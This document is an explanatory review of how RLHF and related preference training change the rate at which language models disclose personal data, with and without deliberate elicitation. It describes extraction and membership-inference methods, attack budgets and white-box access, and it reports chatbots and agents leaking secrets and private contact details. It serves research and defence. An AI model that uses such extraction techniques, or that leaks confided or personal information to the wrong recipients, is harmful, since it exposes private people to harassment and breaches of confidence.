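# How RLHF affects spontaneous and deliberately prompted disclosure of sensitive content

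## What RLHF trains, and what counts as spontaneous or prompted disclosure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it to make chat assistants helpful and to stop them from revealing sensitive content, which is mainly personal data but also includes private or protected text. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) described RLHF, along with a variant that uses AI feedback, as the predominant way of keeping such content out of a model's answers. A common claim is that RLHF works well when nobody is trying to get the content but poorly when somebody is.

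Suppose a web page in a model's training data contains a private person's email address. Disclosure is spontaneous if a user asks the model to draft a letter of complaint to a landlord and the draft gives that address as the contact, although the user didn't ask for it. Disclosure is deliberately prompted if someone wants that person's address and keeps rewording the question and sampling answers from the same model until the address appears. If the claim is correct, RLHF will mostly prevent the first kind of disclosure but often fail to prevent the second.

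Chatbots sometimes accidentally disclose private phone numbers to people who are only looking for a business. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (November 2026) described a Spanish engineer who had received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because Gemini Flash and ChatGPT had given his personal number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (June 2026), a Slovene version of an article by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, describes a Reddit user who got calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, reportedly because Google's generative AI had misdirected them.

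In such an incident, the model may have stored the number during training, read it on a web page during the chat, or made up a plausible number that happened to belong to someone. Only the first two are sources of sensitive content proper, and they call for different remedies. Stored training data sits in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so every copy of the model carries it. Other information arrives while the model is in use, such as when a user pastes in a medical letter or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) opens a mailbox. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) test this second source in *More RLHF, More Trust?* by measuring leakage of synthetic personal data during conversations. They chose this test because helpfulness and privacy can directly conflict there. An assistant that manages a mailbox has to use the addresses in it, so it couldn't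 do its job if it were banned from ever repeating one. The relevant standard is contextual privacy, which means that information flows only where that is appropriate to the setting in which someone shared it.

### From base model to aligned model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Pretraining treats a phone number like any other string. If the same number follows the same name on many pages, predicting it correctly lowers the training error, just as predicting a line of a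 famous poem would.

Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, comes next. The developer continues next-token training on examples of instructions with good answers, counting only the errors on the answers. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 prompts at this stage. OpenAI filtered the prompts for personally identifiable information (PII), such as a named person's email address or phone number. The filter kept customers' details out of the new training data but did not remove anything GPT-3 had already learned from the web.

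The third component is a reward model. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a second network to score each answer, so that the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. The resulting signal is noisy. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted the preferences of labelers outside its training group with about 70% accuracy.

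The labelers recorded whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice, but their checklist had no item for personal data. When a user's request was potentially harmful, they put helpfulness first during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Li and colleagues similarly criticize popular open preference datasets for being mostly crowd-sourced and written for general purposes, though they note that some developers have used proprietary data with added safety labels. The RLHF algorithm does not itself protect personal data, so any protection depends on how far the comparisons in the training data favour answers that protect it.

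The last step adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers score highly. In its standard form, RLHF maximises this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt drawn from a training collection *D*, and *y* is a complete answer. The model in training is π, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reward model's score is *r*(*x*, *y*), and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and the answers the model samples. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the fine-tuned model from which this step started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from π, and it is zero when the two models agree.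 The number β sets the weight of this KL penalty, so a larger β limits how far the model can move from π_ref to increase its reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human preference, and a model optimised hard against it will find answers that score well without being ones people prefer.

The reward depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer, and no term in the objective measures what the weights store. The average runs over the prompts in *D*, so training affects the model's behaviour on prompts unlike those in *D* only through generalisation. The InstructGPT version adds a term that rewards the model for continuing to assign high probability to pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks. It plausibly also helps to preserve memorised passages, since these are part of the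 pretraining text, but this is an inference from the formula.

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. The method rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

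The best attainable model, π*, takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for *r* expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, and when one subtracts the reward of a rejected answer from that of a preferred one, *Z*(*x*) cancels. The comparisons can then train the model directly, by minimising

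$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where *y_w* is the answer the labeler preferred, *y_l* the one the labeler rejected, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

If an answer containing the address scores 5β below a harmless answer, the exact solution for either method divides its odds relative to the harmless one by *e*⁵, or about 148. The exponential is never zero, so any answer the reference model could give remains possible. Real training only approximates this optimum, so it may suppress a particular answer more or less than the formula predicts.

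Preference training includes RLHF, DPO and their variants, and an aligned model is one that has gone through both instruction tuning and preference training. Most current systems also go through further training. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook treats RLHF as one part of a longer "post-training" sequence, which also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR scores answers by an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is right, instead of by human preference. Commercial developers run many rounds of these methods and do not publish the full details, so it is hard to tell which method caused a change in behavior. When a commercial assistant discloses less than a base model does, instruction tuning or an output filter may explain part of the difference that is usually attributed to RLHF. Studies that test the same model before and after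 each stage, as Li and colleagues do with four open models, provide better evidence about preference training itself.

### A scale of effort

It is more useful to sort disclosures by the effort and access involved than only by whether someone was trying to get the information. A user who types a person's name and asks for their email address is trying to get it, but has done nothing to get around a refusal. A specialist who downloads the model's weights and examines its internal computations is also trying. A safeguard may stop the user completely but have no effect on the specialist.

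| Level | What the person does | In the case of the email address |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested output | Asks for something else | The address turns up in a drafted letter |
| Direct request | Plainly asks for the content | The user asks for the named person's address |
| Crafted or repeated prompts | Words the prompts to get round a refusal, or samples many answers | The address appears in one answer among many |
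| Further training | Changes the weights by additional training, then asks | A model that used to decline now gives the address |
| Access to the weights | Runs the model privately and inspects its internal states | The address is recoverable even if no answer contains it |

Unrequested output is spontaneous disclosure. The three levels below "direct request" are forms of targeted elicitation, a deliberate effort to make the model reveal sensitive content. The following sections cover the levels in roughly this order.

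For crafted or repeated prompts, Patil and colleagues measure effort with an attack budget, *B*. An attempt succeeds if the right answer is among *B* candidates that the attacker obtains from the model. They give three reasons for allowing more than one candidate. An attacker may be able to check candidates one by one, as when guessing a password. An attacker may also act on all of them at once, for instance by harassing someone through every address on the list. And a person who asked for their data to be removed would hardly be satisfied to find it reliably among ten candidates. A leak rate is hard to interpret without a budget, because the same model can look safe at *B* = 1 and unsafe at *B* = 20. Patil and colleagues also distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where the attacker holds the weights. Publishing a model's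 weights makes the bottom row of the table available to anyone with the skill and the hardware.

The scale ranks effort and is a poor guide to harm. An unrequested disclosure that is very rare per conversation can still affect many people when a service has hundreds of millions of users. Not every level requires a hostile person, either. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports on models given further reinforcement learning on facts containing no PII. The experimenters probed for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's mail, both by asking for particular people's addresses and with an untargeted probe that named nobody. On the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, recall of targeted addresses rose from 0.155 to 0.370, and the untargeted probe also turned up more real addresses. A developer with no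 interest in anyone's address could therefore increase a model's leakage at several levels of the table at once.

### Memorisation, extraction and the 50-token standard

Much of the evidence about training data concerns memorisation and extraction, which people often treat as the same thing. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes them. Memorisation means that the model's weights store a piece of training data in some form, while extraction means that the model reproduces that piece in its output. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model can hold memorised text that no known prompt brings out.

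Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define two measures of memorisation. A passage is *extractably* memorised if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. It is *discoverably* memorised if the model produces it when prompted with the text that preceded it in the training data. The discoverable measure suits an auditor who holds the training set, and researchers have used it as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract. The extractable measure is closer to what an outsider can do.

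For some years, measures of discoverable and extractable memorisation gave very different results. Discoverable memorisation came to roughly 1% of the training data for many models, while the first extraction attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had verifiably recovered about 0.00001%. Nasr and colleagues found that most of the gap arose because earlier researchers had checked outputs by hand with a search engine. When Nasr's team ran the same attack on nine open models and matched the outputs automatically against the training sets, each model yielded between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorised strings. A low count of extracted text may therefore reflect either weak verification or a safe model. Ordinary tests of an aligned model can also mislead. In the same paper, ChatGPT seemed to emit almost no training data until the team devised an attack specifically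 for it.

In that study, an output counted as extraction only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens, or roughly 37 English words, with the training data. To set this threshold, the researchers compared the training data with news articles that were certain to have been published later, so any overlap had to be chance. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be conservative, and 50 tokens has become the usual minimum.

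Short matches can mistake good prediction for memorisation. A later paper, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), tested this by giving an open base model, OLMo 2 32B, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model exactly reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but also about 1.84% of the passages it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore prediction rather than memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so the stricter standard finds far fewer cases, but nearly all of them are real. The team traced the single false positive behind the 0.04% figure to contamination.

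A yes-or-no test still doesn't measure how often a model would produce a passage. Most chat services choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the probability that a model continues a 50-token opening with the exact next 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a 90% probability, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, the Llama 1 30B model had a probability of 35%, so an attacker who knew the opening would need about three tries on average.

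A model can also memorise text that an attacker has little practical chance of extracting. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by the paper's test, but that an attacker with 100,000 queries could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least probable sequences that counted as memorised would take several times the age of the universe to sample at a thousand queries a second. The paper therefore proposes calling a passage extractably memorised only if its probability exceeds what comparable unseen text achieves and a fixed procedure is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

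These standards fit books and articles better than contact details. An email address is much shorter than 50 tokens, and a model that knows a company's usual format can often guess an employee's address from the name. To show that a model is recalling addresses, a researcher has to compare how often it gets them right with how often it guesses right about people absent from the training data. A correct guess harms the person as much as a recalled address, but the remedies differ, because deleting a record from the weights doesn't stop a model from guessing. Repeating an address that the user has just typed into the conversation is evidence of neither recall nor guessing, because models repeat unseen text on request as readily as training text.

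### Knowing and declining to say

Patil and colleagues gave an early, clear account of the difficulty with RLHF. They write that developers had preferred it to cleaning the training data because cleaning is hard and takes expensive retraining to verify. They raise two objections. The first is that models remained vulnerable to adversarial prompts after RLHF, as other researchers had already shown. The second, a "possibly deeper shortcoming," is that a model may still *know* the sensitive information and merely refrain from giving it. They concede that what it means for a model to know something is disputed, but their objection requires only that the information can be recovered, by a new prompt or by someone who inspects the weights. A regulation may also require a developer to remove a person's data from a model on request, and they doubt that teaching the model to decline would comply.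 They proposed editing the information out of the weights instead, which proved difficult in their experiments.

Their experiments tested edited models, not RLHF, so the claim that RLHF leaves sensitive information in the weights rests on reasoning and on other people's attacks. The reward is the same whether a model has lost an address or still stores it and declines to give it, so nothing in the objective favours erasure. The KL penalty, if anything, favours the smaller change in behaviour. This does not prove that the model keeps the address, because preference training might damage it as a side effect. Only experiments can settle the question. If a model declines to give an address but produces it after a differently worded prompt or after training on unrelated material, and does so more often than guessing would explain, the address was still in the weights when the model declined.

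## How preference training makes unrequested disclosure rarer

An email address stored in a model's weights does harm only when the model writes it out, and preference training can make that very unlikely in ordinary conversations. In RLHF, the developer takes a prompt from the training collection, such as a request for a letter of complaint to a landlord, and the model samples several answers. Suppose that one letter in a hundred includes a stranger's email address, and the reward model scores those letters lower than the rest. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers that score above the average for that prompt more probable and those that score below it less probable, which shifts probability from the letters with the address to the letters without it.

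A labeler who compares two letters will usually prefer the one without a stranger's contact details because they don't belong there, even if the labeler isn't thinking about privacy. Comparisons made purely for helpfulness should therefore teach a reward model to penalise many unrequested disclosures, even if the labelers had no instructions about personal data, as with InstructGPT. This works only when the labeler can see that something is wrong. If a chatbot gives a private individual's phone number as a pharmacy's, the labeler would have to check the number to notice the mistake.

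### How large the effect can be

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results. To see what this does to disclosure, divide the possible answers to one prompt into those that disclose and those that don't, and suppose that every disclosing answer scores Δ lower than every other answer. The rescaling constant then cancels, which leaves

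$$\text{odds of disclosure after training}=\text{odds before}\times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Take a reference model that discloses in 1% of its answers to the prompt, a reward gap of 1 and a KL penalty weight of 0.1:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{-1/0.1}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1}{22{,}026}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2{,}200{,}000}$$

The odds fall from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 2 million, even though a reward gap of 1 is only a moderate preference. At that gap, on the log-odds scale of InstructGPT's reward model, labelers choose the letter without the address about 73% of the time. The drop is large mainly because β is small, and the formula divides the gap by β before taking the exponential. With β = 0.5, the same gap would only bring the odds down to about 1 in 730.

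The probability never reaches zero, so a service that answered 100 million prompts like this one would still produce about 46 disclosures on average. The calculation also applies to a single prompt with a known starting rate and a known gap. If the reward model doesn't penalize a disclosure, Δ is zero and the odds don't change.

### Why common outputs change most

Real training may stop well short of that optimum, especially for rare outputs. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified model that has one adjustable number *s_y* for each possible answer *y* and turns these numbers into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating and rescaling them. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the average reward changes with *s_y* at the rate

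$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_y}=\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where *r̄*(*x*) is the average reward for the prompt. The push against a bad answer is proportional to how probable the answer already is. In practice, the algorithm estimates this push from samples, so it can only penalise what the model happens to write. If training draws 100,000 answers to prompts like the landlord letter and 1% of them disclose an address, the reward model gets about 1,000 disclosures to mark down. If the rate is one in a million, there is only about a 10% chance that even one turns up.

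Suppression therefore slows down as it succeeds, and a disclosure that was rare from the start may never be penalised directly. Unlike the simplified model, a real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so penalising one stranger's address in one letter can make it less likely to add contact details to letters in general, including addresses it never sampled during training. This generalisation probably accounts for much of the benefit in ordinary use, where most requests resemble something in the training collection, but it is less reliable for prompts unlike those in the collection.

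DPO is less limited by what the model samples. Its training data contain the rejected answers, so training can lower the probability of a disclosure that the model would almost never produce, provided someone has included that disclosure in the data.

### Adding comparisons about privacy

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, did this with 100 invented private identifiers. They built pairs of answers in which the preferred answer withheld an identifier and the rejected one revealed it. They call the method Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing, or P3M. Every run included 500 comparisons about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness from a public dataset. The baseline used only these, while the other runs added 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs (the last being the 538 pairs duplicated). They trained two small instruction-tuned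 Gemma models from Google, with 270 million and 2 billion parameters, for 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1. They used five random seeds for the smaller model and three for the larger.

To measure the effect, they treated the identifiers as canaries, which are artificial strings that researchers plant in training data to see what a model retains. They gave the model the beginning of each identifier and recorded the average log-probability per token of the rest. A lower average means the model is less likely to complete the identifier.

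They also ran a membership-inference attack on the larger model. Such an attack tries to identify which records were in the training data. Knowing that a record was included can reveal something private even if the model never repeats it. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

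| Privacy pairs added | Canary score, 270M model | Canary score, 2B model | AUROC, all records | AUROC, helpfulness pairs | AUROC, harmlessness pairs | AUROC, privacy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.95 | −7.35 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.795 | – |
| 269 | −9.49 | −11.76 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.469 |
| 538 | −9.71 | −12.62 | 0.629 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.539 |
| 1,076 | −10.64 | −31.91 | 0.596 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.493 |

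The canary scores fell in every run with privacy pairs. In the 2B model, adding 269 pairs lowered the typical probability of each hidden token from about 1 in 1,550 to about 1 in 130,000. The privacy pairs barely changed the models' accuracy at picking the more helpful of two answers. Accuracy on harmlessness fell steadily in the smaller model as privacy pairs increased, but not in the larger one. It was below 0.5 in every run, including the baselines, which suggests that the models learned little about harmlessness in 100 steps.

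The baseline models had never been trained on the identifiers, though, so their scores show only how probable these strings are without memorization. The experiment therefore demonstrates that training on a few hundred comparisons can push chosen strings far below their ordinary probability, but not that it can suppress information the model learned earlier. Yang and colleagues also tested the same pool of identifiers they used to build the training pairs, so the scores don't measure how well the effect carries over to other people's data.

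The membership results are weaker than the overall column suggests. With 1,076 privacy pairs, the attack worked about as well on the helpfulness and harmlessness records as it had on the baseline model. The overall figure fell to 0.596 at least partly because the test now included privacy pairs, on which the attack did no better than guessing. With 269 or 538 pairs, the attack was less accurate on the helpfulness and harmlessness records. But every run had 100 steps, so adding privacy pairs reduced training on the other records, and this alone might make them harder to detect. Some of the groups behind these figures contained only 17 training records. Yang and colleagues say that P3M is neither a formal privacy guarantee nor a defence against extraction attacks, and they did not test whether prompting could extract the identifiers.

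### What happens to text the model already holds

For text that a model memorised before preference training began, the best evidence comes from programming assistants. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed artificial training data through each stage of RLHF, mainly in Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They generated 6,554 short Python programs. In some, they inserted invented file paths that looked like PII because they contained a person's name and the names of private folders. They then gave the trained model the beginning of a program. They counted the rest as memorised if the model's output was within 10% of the original, measured in character edits, and a control model that had not trained on the programs failed to match it. The control excludes code that any competent model would have guessed.

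In their first experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the programs and then applied RLHF with a reward model that was not trained on them. The fine-tuned model had memorised 319 complete examples. After RLHF, between 43% and 47% of these remained memorised, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. For complete examples, the surviving share is therefore slightly under half, although the abstract reports a majority.

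The penalty made much more difference to the PII-like paths. Before RLHF, the model reproduced them in 54.8% of completions. After RLHF, the rate was unchanged with a penalty weight of 0.5, but fell to 46.8% with a weight of 0.1 and to 12.6% with a weight of 0.005.

This is roughly what the reweighting formula implies when the reward model hasn't been trained to score private paths lower. The reward gap is then close to zero, and a strong or moderate penalty keeps the model's behaviour near its starting point. But a very weak penalty magnifies tiny differences in reward that may have nothing to do with privacy. At a penalty weight of 0.005, a gap of only 0.01 would divide the odds of an answer by about 7, enough to account for most of the fall to 12.6%. The paths may therefore have become rarer because the model drifted rather than because it learned to withhold them.

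Developers can't simply weaken the penalty to get rid of memorised text. When Pappu and colleagues did so in another run, using a reward model trained on the programs, the model being trained ended up answering every prompt with the symbol that opens a Python comment. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores, because comments made up 40–50% of the lines in those programs.

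The survival rates may also understate what the model retained. Pappu and colleagues took only the most probable continuation of each prompt. A path that had become the second most probable would count as gone, although someone who sampled several answers might still find it. On the other hand, their test supplied the original beginning of each program, which an ordinary user would rarely type.

Preference data can also contain private material, since developers often collect comparisons from real users' conversations. Pappu and colleagues found that RLHF led to much less memorisation of such data than direct fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model directly on the programs, it memorised 17.6% of the complete examples and reproduced the PII-like paths in 50% of completions. When they instead used the programs to train the reward model, and the reward model to train the assistant, the figures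 were 0.9% and 0%, even though they had labelled the private paths as good answers so that the reward model would favour them. The model also memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts from the reinforcement learning stage after 70 passes through the data.

The likely reason is that the assistant never receives the text of the comparisons. It receives only a score for what it has written itself, so it would have to write a particular private file path by chance before it could be rewarded for it. For the same reason, RLHF is poorly suited both to teaching a model a rare string and to finding and penalising one that the model has already memorised.

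Methods that learn directly from comparisons lose some of this protection, because the model trains on the text of the answers. Pappu and colleagues tested identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, on Gemma models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the complete examples, about as much as with direct fine-tuning, but reproduced only 0.6% of the PII-like paths. The comparison with RLHF is imperfect because the models differ, but it gives developers who use DPO or IPO a reason to build privacy comparisons from invented details, as Yang and colleagues did, and to keep real personal data out of the preferred answers.

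### What OpenAI trains its models to withhold

Some developers set explicit rules against disclosure rather than relying on general preferences. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, barred the assistant from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was available online (OpenAI, 2025). A broader rule against generating sensitive personal data would also cover disclosures that nobody requested. That rule made an exception for transforming text the user had supplied, so the assistant could translate or summarise a letter with an address in it.

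The examples in the document show why a developer can't train the model to avoid phone numbers altogether. Asked for the contact details of Toronto's mayor, the assistant was supposed to give the office number but not the mayor's personal one. Asked for estate agents in a Texas town, it was supposed to list them with their contact information, and OpenAI counted a refusal as a violation. Asked for the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees, it was supposed to withhold them but suggest a proper way to approach the company. These judgements of contextual privacy require a reward model to score the same kind of string high in one setting and low in another, which is harder to learn than penalising it everywhere.

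OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports how well one of its systems follows such rules. The system is an agent that searches the web and compiles reports, so it could easily assemble a profile of a private person. OpenAI said it had long trained its models to refuse requests for private information such as a home address, and had prepared new safety data for this agent. On 55 hand-written test prompts about personal data, the released system scored 0.96 out of 1, against 0.69 for a version labelled "rails free". On 200 synthetic prompts, the scores were 0.98 and 0.78. The gaps are large, but they don't isolate the effect of preference training. OpenAI also listed a blocklist and abuse monitoring among its privacy safeguards, and post-training includes much besides learning from human comparisons.

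Later scores are higher still. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 1.000 on personal data, up from 0.966 for its predecessor. The test used difficult prompts built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the predecessor's 3.4% error rate doesn't estimate errors in everyday use. Scores from different documents also aren't comparable. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations gave the August and October versions of its GPT-5 chat model scores of 0.876 and 0.908 on personal data, but the GPT-5.1 addendum, published in November, lists the same versions at 0.966 and 1.000.

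None of these scores measures how often a model volunteers sensitive content to someone who wanted something else, but OpenAI has a method that could. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the model would break company rules in normal traffic. OpenAI estimated, for instance, that 99.95% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy. The table of these estimates covers eleven categories of violation but not personal data, which is also missing from the card's table of results on difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published four months later, also has no personal-data score among its results on difficult prompts.

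Even a measured disclosure rate for ordinary traffic would not show how much preference training had lowered it. OpenAI also filters personal information out of its training data, as it reports for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same practice for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A model that memorised fewer addresses would disclose fewer of them even without preference training. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to run the same traffic through the model before and after preference training and count the disclosures each time.

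## What models still disclose in ordinary use

OpenAI's privacy scores mostly come from prompts about personal data. To find out what models disclose when nobody asks for it, researchers have to give them ordinary tasks and inspect the results. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) began this work in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, which examines how chatbots reproduce text from their training data.

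### Copied text in everyday answers

The team assembled 3,696 prompts covering 15 tasks, such as travel posts, recommendation letters, tutorials and film reviews. None was designed to extract training data. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which do not publish their training data, so the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of public web text instead. They counted every run of at least 50 characters that appeared there word for word, excluding text the model could have copied from the prompt. Fifty characters is only eight or nine English words, much shorter than the 50-token minimum in extraction studies. However, the web text ended in March 2022 and the models had probably trained on newer and private material too, so the search would have missed some copying.

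On average, between 7% and 15% of a model's text consisted of passages that matched existing text. Gemini models had the lowest rate and Claude 3 Opus the highest. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Long matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of outputs containing a match of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. One model reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and another reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Overlap rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models.

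Some overlap is inevitable because two people describing a sunset may choose the same words. To account for this, Aerni and colleagues compared the models with people who had written stories, explanations and film reviews for the same kinds of prompt. The median human text contained no match of 50 or more characters, while for some models the median share of text in such matches was as high as 7.5%. Human film reviews were an exception, averaging over 7% overlap, but this was largely due to plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 122 were copies of other reviews. The models also copied nearly twice as much when writing news articles about events before their training cutoff as when writing about later events, which suggests that the overlap came from memorisation as well as common phrasing.

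Most of this overlap is not private. Many of the matches were stock phrases, and the longest were mainly code, with some encyclopedia text and quotations. The researchers did not count personal data separately, so the 7–15% figure is not a rate of privacy leaks. It could also leave out some leaks, since most phone numbers and email addresses are shorter than 50 characters and would count only if the model also copied the text around them.

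The study also does not show how much preference training reduced copying, because it tested only aligned models, not their base models. There is little reason to expect a large reduction for harmless text. A labeler comparing two server tutorials has no reason to mark down the one that contains a standard configuration file, even if the model copied it.

Telling the models to avoid text that exists online reduced their overlap with it on average. The overlap rate fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models, but the models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

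After The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the company argued, as Aerni and colleagues describe it, that extraction attacks violate its usage policies and that "regurgitation" is otherwise rare. In this study, regurgitation is rare if it means copying a passage of 1,000 characters, which happened in one output in 10,000, but fairly common if it means copying a distinctive phrase of eight or nine words. The results do refute the stronger view that copying happens only under attack.

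It is still unclear how much personal data current models disclose in ordinary use. The misdirected calls to private phone numbers show that chatbots sometimes give such numbers to people who want something else, but not how often they do so. The models in the study also date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times.

### Secrets in the conversation

An assistant can also disclose information that it received while working. The standard of contextual privacy comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared. An assistant may properly include a patient's medical history in a message to a specialist, but including the same history in a message to the patient's employer is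 a serious violation, even though only the recipient and purpose have changed. As with the phone numbers in OpenAI's Model Spec, the model has to judge each message by its recipient and purpose.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of this ability. Its four tiers become steadily more realistic. In the first, the model only rates how sensitive a type of information is. In the second, it judges whether a particular use of the information would meet people's expectations. The third consists of 270 stories in which one character confides a secret to another, who later has a reason to tell a third person. The model writes what the confidant should say. In the fourth, the model receives a meeting transcript in which some participants discuss a secret about a colleague before that colleague arrives. It must then write a summary for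 everyone, or a list of tasks for the colleague, that leaves out the secret but keeps the important public information.

The correlation between GPT-4's judgements and people's fell from 0.8 in the first tier to 0.1 in the third. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 22% of the third-tier stories and ChatGPT in 93%. In the fourth tier, the rates were 39% for GPT-4 and 57% for ChatGPT, although the instructions told both models to protect privacy. The models date from 2023, and the fourth tier used only 20 transcripts. Still, a model could rate a medical condition as very sensitive and then include it in a summary for the wrong person.

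Small open models still show a similar gap. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A simple classifier could detect the concept of privacy perfectly from the models' internal states, yet they leaked the secret in 24% to 39% of ConfAIde's third-tier stories. Llama 3.1 8B leaked it in 24% and refused in 70%. Models like these seem better at recognising private information than at applying that knowledge when they write.

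### Agents that share too much

Agents face this problem more often than chatbots, because they search mailboxes, calendars and documents and then send messages to other people. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests in a simulated workspace. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also includes personal items. For each of 117 scenarios, the test specifies what the message must include and leave out. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half.

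Good performance on the task did not predict discretion. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the necessary information in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked sensitive information in 13.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the necessary information in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. An agent that copies the whole list will always include the office supplies, so a developer who measures only task completion may reward oversharing.

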